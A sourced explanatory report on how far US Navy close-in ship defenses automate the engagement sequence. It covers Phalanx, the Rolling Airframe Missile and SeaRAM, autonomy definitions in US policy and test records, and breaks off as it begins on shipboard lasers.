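# Automation in Ship Point Defense, from Guns to Missiles and Lasers

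## Close-in ship defense and the steps a machine can perform

Point defense at sea protects a single ship against weapons already heading for it, at ranges up to roughly ten kilometers. It is the innermost of several layers of defense. A warship in a carrier group relies first on fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and uses point defense against whatever gets past them. The usual tool is a close-in weapon system, or CIWS (pronounced "sea-whiz"), a self-contained mount with its own sensors, computer and weapon. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, that most large modern warships carry some variant, built around a gun, a missile launcher or both. The standard American example is Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that has been at sea since 1980 and can find, track and shoot at a missile without a human order for each shot.

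Navies are now adding short-range missiles and lasers to these guns, or replacing the guns with them. Shooting down a missile involves several separate jobs, and a computer can do some of them without doing the rest. Determining whether each newer weapon automates more of the work therefore requires looking at each job separately.

### Why ships need a last layer

Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly the last stretch a few meters above the waves. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile that low from the ship's radar until it is typically a few tens of kilometers away. The crew may then have time for one or two attempts with longer-range missiles. If those miss, or if the radar detects the attacker late, only the short-range weapons remain.

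On January 30, 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile in the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, announced only the interception and that Houthi militants in Yemen had fired the missile. A senior defense official then confirmed to reporters that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship and that Gravely had used its Phalanx gun to stop it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, described it as the gun's first use in that conflict. In earlier attacks, American destroyers had intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

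Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of one Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a missile eight miles away would arrive in about 40 seconds, and one a mile away in about five. Nobody has publicly explained why Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped the incoming missile sooner, and the official who spoke to Military Times declined to comment. The case is good evidence that outer layers can fail against even a single missile, but it doesn't show how often they do.

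Most drones are slower than cruise missiles and easier to hit, but an attacker can afford to send many of them, and a small one may get close before the crew has identified it. *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (Naval News, 2026) describes a June 2025 incident in which drones came within a mile of the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner, which was off Israel to defend against ballistic missiles. One drone was already inside the minimum range of the ship's missiles, which need some distance to clear the launcher, turn and steer, so the crew fired at it with the 5-inch deck gun instead.

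Attacks in 2026 mixed the two threats. Iran sent small boats, missiles and drones against two destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to defense officials cited in WTKR's *Norfolk-based USS Truxtun dodges Iranian onslaught while transiting Strait of Hormuz*. Another destroyer, USS Spruance, shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a Middle East deployment, according to Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*. A ship can manage sixteen targets over a deployment of months, but might not manage sixteen in two minutes. Navies call it a saturation attack when more weapons arrive together than the defense can engage in the time available. The ship also needs enough ammunition. One lesson Navy commanders drew from the Red Sea was the need for a "deep magazine" against drones, according to Warrior Maven's *U.S. Navy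 has new weapons to counter drone swarms at sea*.

Two pressures drive automation in point defense. A person has very little time to think when a missile appears late, and can't keep up with everything that needs attention when many drones attack at once.

### The engagement sequence

To defend a ship against an attack, people or machines must carry out the engagement sequence, which consists of detection, tracking, identification, weapon choice, authorization, firing and kill assessment. The word "automatic" means something slightly different at each step.

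Detection means picking out a contact among sensor returns from waves, rain and birds. For decades, human operators did this by watching a screen. In automatic detection, the computer filters the returns and declares a contact itself. One common filter discards echoes from stationary objects.

Tracking joins successive returns into a path with a speed, a course and a height. An automatic tracker opens a new track, updates it several times a second and drops it when the returns stop. On a ship with many sensors, the system must also work out whether blips on different radars are the same object. The Ship Self-Defense System, a set of central computers on some American warships, does this by combining radar detections with data from receivers that pick up an attacker's radio and radar emissions, and from the transponder system that friendly aircraft use to answer an electronic challenge.

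Identification is harder than tracking because it requires determining whether an object belongs to an enemy. Automated systems do this with rules, such as classifying a track as a likely missile if it is fast, low, heading toward the ship and silent when challenged. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can match part of that pattern. An identification error is more serious than a tracking error because every later step depends on the identification being correct.

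Weapon choice means selecting a missile, gun, jammer or decoy to use against a threat. For a self-contained mount with one gun, the only choice is which target to engage first. A combat system, the set of central computers that merges a ship's sensor data and directs several weapons, may have many options. The Ship Self-Defense System, for example, can fire weapons, jam, launch decoys or do several of these together.

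Authorization is permission to shoot. In practice, a person gives an automatic system this permission in advance and in general terms. The everyday sense of "automatic" misleads most at this step because it suggests that no human gave permission. The crew may load criteria into the combat system beforehand, stating which tracks it may engage, with what, and whether automatically; navies call these criteria engagement doctrine. Or an operator may turn a switch that permits one mount to fire at whatever meets its built-in threat criteria. Either way, a person authorizes a kind of engagement before anyone knows which object will meet the criteria. People disagree about whether that is as good as permission for a particular shot, and the answer probably depends on how much else is flying nearby.

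Firing covers aiming, timing and correction. Machines have done nearly all of this for a long time, because no gunner aiming by eye can hit an object moving at 300 meters per second. With a guided missile, firing also includes steering after launch.

Kill assessment is the judgment that the target has been stopped and the weapon is free for the next one. A computer can make this judgment from the track by detecting that the object has broken up, fallen, or turned away. A late judgment wastes the gun's ammunition on wreckage, while a premature one leaves a live missile still approaching the ship.

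A weapon can be automated at some of these steps and not at others, so a single label for the whole weapon hides most of what matters. One ship might detect, track and identify by machine, wait for a human order, and then fire and assess by machine. Another might do all seven steps by machine when the threat is high and only three in a busy port. The Ship Self-Defense System allows this range of use. Crews can use it only to recommend when to engage and with which weapon, or set it to do the engaging. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a National Defense University publication, similarly asks anyone who calls a system autonomous to specify which component functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in operational practice. Operational practice matters because the setting a crew actually uses can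 be far less automatic than the most automatic setting available.

### Phalanx

General Dynamics based the Navy's baseline system on an Army anti-aircraft vehicle with a 20 mm gun, which it set out to automate for ships, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps. A prototype went aboard USS King for evaluation in 1973. In another test, on a decommissioned destroyer, testers fired several kinds of missile at the ship and the gun shot down every one. This was strong evidence that the gun could aim and react, but weaker evidence that it could identify targets, because everything flying at the ship was a target the testers had sent.

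The Phalanx mount carries a search radar and a separate tracking radar under a white dome, with the gun below. The maker's brochure, General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), also lists an infrared camera with its own automatic tracker, and gives the gun's rate of fire as either 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute and its magazine capacity as 1,550 rounds.

Phalanx was unusual because its radar tracks the outgoing shells as well as the target. Its computer can measure the gap between the two and shift the aim to close it, a method engineers call closed-loop spotting. An ordinary fire-control computer calculates where the target will be, points the gun there and relies on that calculation, though wind, barrel wear and the ship's roll all introduce small errors. At its higher rate of fire, Phalanx fires 75 rounds per second, so a correction can take effect within the same burst.

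General Dynamics describes Phalanx as the only deployed CIWS capable of "completely autonomous" search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The claim that it is the only one warrants some skepticism, since General Dynamics sells the system. The list of functions is sound, and it covers the whole engagement sequence except weapon choice, which is hardly necessary with a single gun.

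The crew controls the mount remotely, from a panel near it or from one in the combat information center, the room where the crew directs the ship in combat. Phalanx has two main modes. In manual mode, it searches for, tracks and evaluates targets by itself, and shows a "recommend fire" signal when it classes one as a threat. The operator then fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies the threat, opens fire and assesses whether the target has been destroyed, all without waiting for an operator. An operator can still override it and break off the engagement.

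In both manual and automatic mode, the machine finds the target, tracks it, classifies it as a threat and aims the gun. Manual mode requires an operator's order before the gun fires, while in automatic mode the gun fires unless the operator stops it. The operator supervises automatic mode by choosing when to turn it on, watching the tracks, and being ready to stop a mistaken engagement within seconds.

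According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the computer in an early version of the gun, when under automatic control, ranked the first six threats it picked up at about 9,100 meters and engaged at about 3,600 meters. Ranking is also a decision, and an important one when several missiles arrive together, but no operator makes it at the time.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a human normally controls the gun directly but can switch to automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on such weapons, so he is well placed to know how the department thinks about them. However, his policy essay describes the practice only briefly and gives no figures from ships' logs on how often crews use automatic mode. In the best-known recent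 case, CENTCOM's announcement on Gravely named neither the weapon nor the mode. Automatic mode is a reasonable guess because the missile was five seconds from the hull.

Later versions of Phalanx improved what the gun could detect and hit. The first production version had trouble with targets at high elevation, and its successor had a better search antenna. A new computer then let the gun follow maneuvering missiles and coordinate with other weapons. The next version, Block 1B, added the infrared camera, which let it engage small boats and slow or hovering aircraft. These changes automated no new steps in the sequence, because the first version already performed them all, but they widened the range of targets the machine could be used against. A simple comparison of modes would miss this kind of growth in automation.

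### Semi-autonomous, autonomous and operator-supervised

American policy sorts weapons of this kind into categories based almost entirely on one step. The governing directive, 3000.09, first appeared in 2012, and the current definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets on its own once someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is also designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

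A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person keeps control over the decision to select the target. The Department of Defense lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in at the end. Together, these functions make up nearly the whole engagement sequence.

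Phalanx in manual mode fits that description because the machine recommends a particular track and the operator decides whether to shoot at it. The directive requires the operator to control that decision but contains no test of how well or how long the operator must think. An operator who has a few seconds and a "recommend fire" light therefore meets the requirement, though one could reasonably object that such an operator is hardly selecting anything.

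In automatic mode the gun is autonomous under the definitions, because the computer selects the targets. For the crew to have selected a "specific target group", they would have to choose a discrete set of objects, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft. Deciding in advance that the gun should shoot at fast objects heading for the ship only specifies a general class of target. Because the operator can override the gun, Phalanx in this mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

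And the label sticks to the whole weapon. The department counts a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes among the autonomous ones, so Phalanx remains an autonomous weapon system under the policy even on a ship whose crew never leaves manual mode. (It does not need the extra high-level approval that some autonomous weapons require, because the policy exempts supervised defenses of crewed ships against this sort of attack.)

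The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes the categories in more familiar terms. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop," supervised ones a human "on the loop," and fully autonomous ones a human "out of the loop." Horowitz would like to retire these phrases. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and he writes that its drafters left the words out on purpose because they imply a continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." For Phalanx, Horowitz finds that people exercise this judgment when a commander authorizes the use of the gun to defend the ship and when an operator switches it to automatic.

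His argument works well for a warship under missile attack in open water, where almost anything fast and inbound is hostile. It is weaker near an airport or a friendly air patrol, where the decision to switch modes includes the risk of every later identification error. The word "appropriate" can cover both cases, and the Congressional Research Service quotes an official paper that calls it a flexible term with no fixed level of judgment.

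According to the same primer, the definitions rest on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. So a gun from 1980 with a simple threat program can be autonomous, while a much newer homing missile is semi-autonomous if a person picked its target before launch.

Target selection can also happen in different places on a ship. Phalanx selects targets within its own mount, which holds its sensors, computer and gun. When a central combat system picks the target and passes it to a launcher, the launcher may decide very little itself. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses this division in modern warfare generally. It argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or munition that delivers it. The paper was written with a revision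 of the directive in view, as a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, had ordered an update within 90 days. Its examples come mostly from drone warfare in Ukraine, but the problem is familiar aboard ship, where central computers have been able to fire several kinds of weapon automatically for decades.

### What would count as more automation

The Phalanx gun system's automatic mode already runs from search to kill assessment without a human order, so a newer missile or laser system cannot automate more of that sequence. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily rise with each new effector (the part of a weapon that acts on the target, whether shell, missile or laser beam), though the assumption is somewhat plausible because newer weapons have better sensors and faster computers, and the attacks they face leave less time. A newer system could be more automatic than Phalanx only in other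 ways. For example, crews might leave it in automatic mode more of the time, use it against a wider range of targets, or let the combat system choose among several weapons.

Three things about each weapon matter here. The first is decision time, the interval between a usable track and the last moment at which firing can begin and still succeed. A weapon with a longer reach may lengthen this interval and give a person more time to decide than Phalanx allows. The second is magazine depth, the number of engagements a weapon can carry out before it needs reloading, recharging or cooling. It affects how freely a crew can let a machine shoot, since wasting a burst of shells matters less than wasting one of a handful of missiles. The third is who or what authorizes fire, and under which settings. This is the most direct measure of the three but also the hardest to find out, because manufacturers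 publish ranges and rates of fire far more readily than navies publish their engagement doctrine.

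## The Rolling Airframe Missile and SeaRAM

The Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM) is the US Navy's main alternative to the Phalanx gun for last-stage defense. The Navy fires it from two kinds of launcher. One holds 21 missiles, has no sensors of its own, and fires on orders from the ship's combat system. The other, SeaRAM, is a Phalanx mount with 11 missiles in place of the gun. Both fire the same missile, so comparing them helps separate the automation in the missile from the automation in the equipment that orders it to fire.

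The United States and Germany jointly developed RAM, a small supersonic missile. It is 2.8 meters long and 127 millimeters in diameter, and it weighs 73 kilograms. *Rolling Airframe Missile* (Elko, Howard and colleagues, 2001) traces the rocket motor, warhead and fuze to the Sidewinder air-to-air missile, and the original infrared seeker to the shoulder-fired Stinger. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed RAM's new guidance method after the U.S. Navy called in 1973 for a defense against anti-ship cruise missiles.

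### From launch to intercept

Before launch, the ship's search radar supplies the target's position. If the attacker's own radar is on, a receiver on the ship picks up the signal and supplies its frequency. The combat system matches the two and designates the target to the launcher, which swings toward it.

*Free Gyro Imaging IR Sensor In Rolling Airframe Missile Application* (Walter, 1999), a paper from the missile's manufacturer, Raytheon, describes the launch sequence. The launcher sends the missile the target's range, speed, bearing, elevation and radio frequency, and updates them periodically. Once the target is close enough to engage, the launcher sends three irreversible commands, which start cooling the infrared detector, switch on the roll sensor and the fuze's battery, and activate the batteries in the steering section. A final message ends the updates, and the rocket motor fires.

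From then on the missile needs nothing from the ship. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) contrasts RAM with the Sea Sparrow, a longer-range missile on some of the same ships. The version described there homes on radar energy that the ship must keep bouncing off the target, and each illuminating radar can follow only one target at a time. A RAM launcher can fire at another target as soon as the missile leaves.

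The missile rolls as it flies so that two antennas on its front can measure the direction of the attacker's radar signal. A radio wave arriving at an angle reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and the difference gives the angle, but only in the plane that contains both antennas. As the missile rolls, that plane sweeps through every orientation, so a second pair is unnecessary. The roll also lets a single pair of steering fins push the missile in any direction.

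The missile first heads for the source of the radio signal and points its infrared sensor at the same spot. It then switches to proportional navigation, turning in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. When the line of sight stops rotating, the two are on a collision course. Once the infrared sensor detects a hot object with the right intensity, size, motion and rate of growth, it takes over for the last part of the flight because it is more accurate. If it finds no such object, the radio seeker can guide the missile to the target alone.

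This method works only when the attacker's radar is on. A heat-seeking missile emits no radar signal, and a missile that switches on its radar very late leaves little time to use the signal. Later versions of RAM therefore have an infrared-only mode, which requires the ship to aim more accurately. Thomas and colleagues write that RAM "flies blind" between launch and the start of the infrared search. Its course during that time depends on the ship's estimate of where the target will be.

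The missile then searches a patch of sky in a pattern that the ship's equipment selected before launch. The pattern is a circle if the ship has a good three-dimensional fix on the target, or a vertical sweep if the target's height is uncertain. A larger pattern is less likely to miss the target but takes longer to cover. The launcher must also point accurately, and Elko and colleagues describe checking this with a camera inside an empty missile canister. To measure the total error from radar to launcher, engineers compared the target's position in the camera's picture with the direction the launcher was pointing.

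During the search, software in the missile groups bright points into objects and opens a track file for each one. It drops objects that don't persist, rates the rest by features such as brightness, motion and how quickly they grow, and steers for the one with the highest rating. Walter lists the possible classifications as target, background, countermeasure and "leading RAM missile," meaning another RAM that the ship fired earlier. There is no category for a friendly aircraft, so the ship has to check before launch that the target isn't one.

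The missile can also change targets. If an earlier RAM has already destroyed its designated target, the software searches for another. A Phalanx shell can't do this, so in one respect the missile is more automated than the gun. The feature makes sense in a raid on a ship in open water, where a second hot object near the first is probably another attacker. But the crew or the combat system chose only the original target, and the missile selects the replacement when the ship can no longer send it anything.

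### Versions of the missile

The first version, Block 0, reached the American fleet in 1993. It always began by homing on radio signals, so it worked only against missiles that emitted them. In January 1994 the Navy set a requirement for a missile that could also engage attackers that emitted no radar signal or emitted one very late. This led to Block 1, which had a new infrared seeker, digital processing and the infrared-only mode. The Navy approved Block 1 for full production in February 2000.

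By 1999, according to Walter, the Navy and its partners had fired Block 0 more than 120 times, with a success rate above 95%. Block 1 then succeeded in every firing of its final test series. It was fired from the Self-Defense Test Ship, which is uncrewed so that testers can send real missiles and fast drones at it without endangering anyone. The targets included a sea-skimming Exocet missile, a fast diving target, a fast maneuvering one, and a target with a faint infrared signature in the glare of the sun on the water. The only raid listed had two fast targets, one behind the other. These results are decent evidence that the guidance works against difficult individual targets but much weaker evidence about large raids, and they come from the company that makes the missile.

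In June 1997 the Navy asked for the missile to be able to hit helicopters, aircraft and small boats as well. This mainly required new software, because such targets often cross in front of a ship instead of heading straight for it, so the missile had to aim ahead of them and search from side to side. Elko and colleagues ran simulations in which the combat system's predictions became inaccurate when a crossing target turned. They recommended a search pattern wide enough to cover the target whether it kept crossing or turned toward the ship.

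The next designation, Block 1A, appears together with Block 1 in DOT&E's *Rolling Airframe Missile (RAM) Block 2*, which lists infrared improvements against non-emitting missiles for both. (DOT&E, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon office that oversees weapons tests independently of the services that buy the weapons.)

DefenceTalk's *First-of-its-Kind Rolling Airframe Missile Wind Tunnel Test* (2008) describes Block 2's new rocket motor and new steering system with four independent axes, both meant to help the missile catch attackers that maneuver hard. Block 2 also has a better radio receiver for homing on newer kinds of missile radar, but keeps the Block 1 warhead. It entered service in May 2015.

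Raytheon announced successful guided flight tests of the next upgrade, Block 2A, in June 2019, according to Seapower's *Upgraded RAM Missile Ready for U.S. Navy* (2019). The War Zone's *Rolling Airframe Missiles To Arm Arleigh Burke Destroyer Fleet* describes a further upgrade, Block 2B, with an improved infrared seeker and a data link that lets missiles in one salvo cooperate. The description suggests, but does not state, that the missiles use the link to divide targets among themselves. If they do, Block 2B moves part of weapon assignment from the ship to the missiles. DOT&E urged the Navy in 2018 to test this version before sending it to the fleet. RAM is still in production for the Navy and is included in *FY2027 Weapons*, a budget document from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

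### The launcher that depends on the combat system

The 21-round Mk 49 launcher arms aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and the Freedom class of littoral combat ships, which are small warships for coastal waters. The launcher cannot find targets, so on the carriers and amphibious ships the Ship Self-Defense System finds them and handles every other step up to the order to fire.

Roe's *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* describes a 1991 forerunner on these ships with automatic, semiautomatic and manual modes. It could take an engagement from detection to the firing order without an operator, but an operator could override it in any mode. If a target's identification changed to "friend," the program canceled the assignment of a weapon to it. A typical sequence lasted 20 to 70 seconds. Roe also mentions that some operators were "severely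 overloaded," a good reason to automate more of their work.

The Ship Self-Defense System had its first live demonstration in June 1993, aboard the amphibious ship USS Whidbey Island. According to Norcutt (2001), in *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*, it combined seven sensors and three weapon systems, and used RAM and Phalanx to engage a towed decoy and a remotely piloted jet almost simultaneously, automatically from detection to firing. Fully automatic use of RAM is therefore about as old as the missile's service in the American fleet. The demonstration showed that the software could coordinate the weapons but, like the early Phalanx trials, it was a weak test of identification.

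The more capable Mk 2 version followed, and the account by Thomas and colleagues makes it possible to follow a threat through it.

In one account, a carrier has a long-range radar that rotates every five seconds, a height-measuring radar that rotates every four, and a horizon-search radar that rotates every two. Each has a weakness. For example, the horizon radar cannot detect a target high above it, and the long-range radar is slow to register when a target turns. A network called the Cooperative Engagement Capability combines the radars' measurements with those from other ships into a single track. The Ship Self-Defense System then filters the same measurements again for its own weapons, because steering a launcher requires a faster response than planning which weapon to use next.

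An ordinary surveillance system might wait for four detections in seven sweeps before it opens a track. With a radar that rotates once every five seconds, that takes at least 15 seconds, which is a large part of the time available. The self-defense software can open a track after one to three detections. A single detection is enough if the shift in the echo's frequency shows that the object is approaching fast and will arrive soon.

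**Deciding whether the track is real.** Opening tracks quickly would produce more false ones, and a ship that fires automatically can't tolerate many of those. The software therefore gives each track a quality score, which starts as

quality = log₁₀ (1 / expected false tracks per hour).

A score of 3 means that the system would expect one false track of this kind in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A score of 6 means one in a million hours, or about 114 years. Each new detection raises the score, by an amount that depends on how easily a stray echo could have landed in the same place. The probability of that is

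P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ,

where A is the size of the window in which the system expects the next detection, G is the size of the whole region, and N is the number of contacts per sweep. Suppose that the window covers a thousandth of the region. With 10 contacts, P is about 1%, and the new detection adds a lot to the score. With 200 contacts, perhaps from rough seas or a nearby coast, P is about 18%, and it adds less. A missed detection lowers the score.

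The engagement doctrine sets the score that a track must exceed before the system may fire automatically. This threshold is normally higher than the one for recommending an engagement to the crew. But the crew's doctrine can also permit a "quick reaction" setting when conditions allow, which uses the lower threshold for automatic fire as well. A track that would otherwise have produced only a recommendation can then trigger a missile. Two ships may therefore both be in automatic mode while one requires much stronger evidence than the other before firing.

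The quality score measures confidence that an object exists, and a friendly helicopter tracked by four radars would score very high, so identification needs separate checks. Just before an engagement, the system can request electronic friend-or-foe challenges, at least three if there is time. It spaces them out because an aircraft may be in a spot where radio signals fade and its reply cannot get through. A very late detection may not leave enough time for three.

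An assessment of the earlier Mk 1 version, published by the Federation of American Scientists, found it effective against subsonic, low-flying missiles. It also found the system suitable for its operators, assuming a planned software change would require them to acknowledge discrepancies in identification. The change would add a human step to a highly automated system at the point where a machine's mistake would be most serious.

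If RAM is the weapon, the system must also choose between radio homing and the infrared-only mode. According to Elko and colleagues, the Mk 1 version compared the direction of a radar signal with the direction of a radar track, then checked whether the track's speed and behavior fitted the missile type indicated by the signal. It selected radio homing only if everything matched and the signal was strong enough. No operator could reliably make these checks for several missiles in the time available.

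Modern tests show how much the missile's performance depends on these preparations. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2015 covered 25 firings of Block 2 from the Self-Defense Test Ship, 8 developmental and 17 operational. DOT&E confirmed no reliability failures in the missiles, but several missed their target in one scenario because of faults in how the combat system worked with Block 2.

Carriers and some amphibious ships fire the longer-range Evolved Sea Sparrow first and RAM afterwards. Burning debris from the first intercept can confuse RAM's infrared seeker, so the software is supposed to time the shots to avoid it, but it failed to do so in testing. The ship's electronic-warfare receiver also detected certain radar signals too late, which made the missiles fired at those targets less effective. All of these failures occurred in work that the ship's machines do before launch. An operator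 who approved each shot would probably not have prevented any of them, because a person has no practical way to check for such errors in timing and data.

By March 2016 a ship had deployed with RAM Block 2, although the Navy had not finished testing the missile. DOT&E told Congress that it had too little data to describe the missile's performance against all the missiles it was meant to stop. The Navy had not tested it against helicopters, slow aircraft or boats, a gap that matters more now that slow drones are a common threat.

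The Navy completed the tests in March 2018 with computer simulations, and in September DOT&E judged Block 2 effective and suitable. This is the strongest independent endorsement of the missile on the public record. Its basis is hard to judge because the details are in a classified report and the public summary gives no hit rates. The summary also does not mention whether the Navy had corrected the faults of 2015.

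Such verdicts rely heavily on simulation. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*, from its fiscal year 2022 report, explains that live firings are too expensive and dangerous to cover every kind of attack. The Navy first fires missiles from the uncrewed test ship, then from a ship of the class in question, and uses the results to validate a computer model. The model estimates the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that the ship defeats a whole raid. The method is sensible, but its results for large raids depend on the model's accuracy.

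A new version of the combat system's software, Baseline 12, makes "major changes to engagement doctrine and weapon scheduling algorithms," according to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*. The Navy planned to start operational tests of it in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Earlier testing was also unfinished when DOT&E reported on fiscal year 2024. The Navy had not carried out eight of nine planned tests for one group of amphibious ships, and there were too few data to determine how well the system on the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford could stop anti-ship missiles.

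### SeaRAM

Unlike a launcher run by the ship's central computers, SeaRAM has its own search-and-track radar, camera and threat evaluation, all retained from the Phalanx Block 1B. According to the U.S. Navy's *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021), it "automatically detects, evaluates, tracks, engages, and performs kill assessment." It first deployed in 2009 on a littoral combat ship.

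That list of functions is almost identical to the one for Phalanx because SeaRAM inherited most of the equipment. A navy that replaces the Phalanx gun with SeaRAM gets a longer range and a projectile that homes by itself, but the part that identifies threats is a modified version of the old one. SeaRAM is thus a fairly clear case of a newer weapon that adds little automation before firing.

SeaRAM needed its own electronic-warfare sensors because RAM must have the frequency of the attacker's radar before launch to home on its signal. Phalanx can aim its gun without any information about that radar.

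A standalone mount has fewer sources of information than the Ship Self-Defense System, so the crew or the rest of the ship has to supply information about the wider situation. But the mount can still search for threats when the ship's main radar is busy or the central combat system cannot control a RAM launcher.

The Navy needed to protect four destroyers based at Rota, Spain, while they watched for ballistic missiles. The ships were "putting all their radar energy up in space," Rear Admiral Jon Hill said in USNI News' *Navy Integrating SeaRAM on Rota-Based DDGs, First Installation Complete in November* (2015). Their older version of Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, had to switch between ballistic-missile defense and ordinary air defense. The Navy considered stationing a second ship nearby, then chose SeaRAM to meet an urgent request from the fleet. The Navy had no spare systems,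 so Hill took equipment from a foreign sale.

Nobody had paired SeaRAM with an Aegis ship before. Hill told USNI News that the main danger was that the mount, which overlooked the ship's vertical missile launchers, might fire while one of the ship's own missiles was launching. Hill called preventing this the "fundamental bit of integration." A standalone weapon can't remove this risk, because its firing has to be coordinated with the rest of the ship.

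Urgency also affected the testing. The Navy fired SeaRAM from the Self-Defense Test Ship between December 2015 and March 2016, and tested it on the destroyer USS Porter off Spain that March. DOT&E had not approved a plan for any of these tests, and the Navy's operational test command did not conduct them, because SeaRAM was not a formal acquisition program with approved requirements. DOT&E reported to Congress in December 2016 that the Navy had deployed SeaRAM on destroyers without any operational testing.

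DOT&E found that SeaRAM had shown some capability against anti-ship cruise missiles. But the data were few and the target drones did not adequately represent advanced missiles, and the results therefore did not support "a meaningful and quantitative assessment" of whether SeaRAM could protect a destroyer. The Navy had no drone that could imitate missiles with a supersonic final stage, so nobody could assess SeaRAM against them. DOT&E also wanted evidence that the destroyer's other weapons would not make SeaRAM less effective. In 2016 the Navy was therefore relying on the separate records of RAM and the Phalanx radar, with limited evidence about the two together on a destroyer, though this does not mean that SeaRAM works badly.

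DOT&E's most specific criticism was that SeaRAM's electronic-warfare sensors kept it from using Block 2's full capability. It recommended upgrading the sensors but did not publicly explain the problem. A likely reason is that Block 2 could home on newer kinds of radar signal, one of its main improvements, but the sensors, which handle an earlier step in the sequence, may not have improved enough to detect or describe those signals well.

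Raytheon later publicized a live firing at China Lake, a test range in California. Shephard Media's *SeaRAM in new demonstration* reports that SeaRAM detected, tracked and hit an incoming target with a Block 2 missile while a Phalanx mount was nearby, as it would be on a destroyer. The test partly addresses how SeaRAM behaves next to other weapons, but it involved only one target, and the account comes from the manufacturer.

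In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E reported that both classes of littoral combat ship had deployed without an operational test of their defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. The Independence class, which carries SeaRAM, had taken the system to sea thirteen years earlier.

### Replacing Phalanx

Despite the gaps in testing, the Navy has chosen to put RAM on many more ships. By 2023, at least eight destroyers had SeaRAM and kept a Phalanx at the front. In its fiscal year 2025 budget request, the Navy proposed replacing Phalanx on its Arleigh Burke destroyers with RAM launchers. The War Zone found plans for 72 ships in the request, but no completion date.

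The choice of launcher depends on the ship's combat system. Destroyers with the latest Aegis software are to receive the 21-round launcher, which would move target selection from a self-contained mount to the central combat system. Those with incompatible combat systems are to receive SeaRAM, which would keep target selection in the mount.

The case for replacing the 20 mm gun with RAM is that the missile reaches farther and can follow targets that turn sharply. But the launcher's 11 missiles could run out quickly against a swarm of drones, and sailors have to reload it by hand on deck.

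Phalanx will remain in service for now. Army Recognition's *US Navy Sets Course for Sustained Fleet Protection with Phalanx CIWS* describes a large inventory on destroyers, cruisers, carriers and amphibious ships, all of which needs regular overhauls. But other navies are choosing SeaRAM for new ships. Australia plans to buy 11 upgraded Mogami-class frigates, and Raytheon won a contract in May 2026 to supply SeaRAM for the first three, according to Kuper's *Phalanx with missiles instead of bullets* (2026).

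On some American destroyers, the forward position that the designers intended for a Phalanx now holds a laser.

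## How a shipboard laser engages a target

A laser weapon heats one spot on a target until something fails. The beam may melt a hole in the skin, weaken a wing until it snaps, set fuel alight or burn out a camera. A shell or warhead does its damage in an instant, but a laser usually needs seconds, and the beam must stay on the same spot throughout. Engineers call this spot the aimpoint and the required time the dwell time.

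Navies now favor solid-state lasers, which turn the ship's electricity into near-infrared light inside a glass fiber or a slab of solid material. Car and truck makers use tens of thousands of fiber lasers to cut and weld metal, according to *Navy Shipboard Lasers for Surface, Air, and Missile Defense* (O'Rourke, 2015). Those lasers work on stationary metal within arm's reach. Shipboard lasers, by contrast, have a range of about a mile, and perhaps eventually a few miles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026).

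### One engagement in order

An engagement begins when the ship's radar or combat system gives the laser the target's direction and range. The laser's telescope magnifies a tiny patch of sky, so it is poorly suited to searching on its own. In an October 2021 land test of the laser now aboard the destroyer USS Preble, the Aegis combat system sent the laser a fast target's track, the laser's optics picked up the target, and the beam came on.

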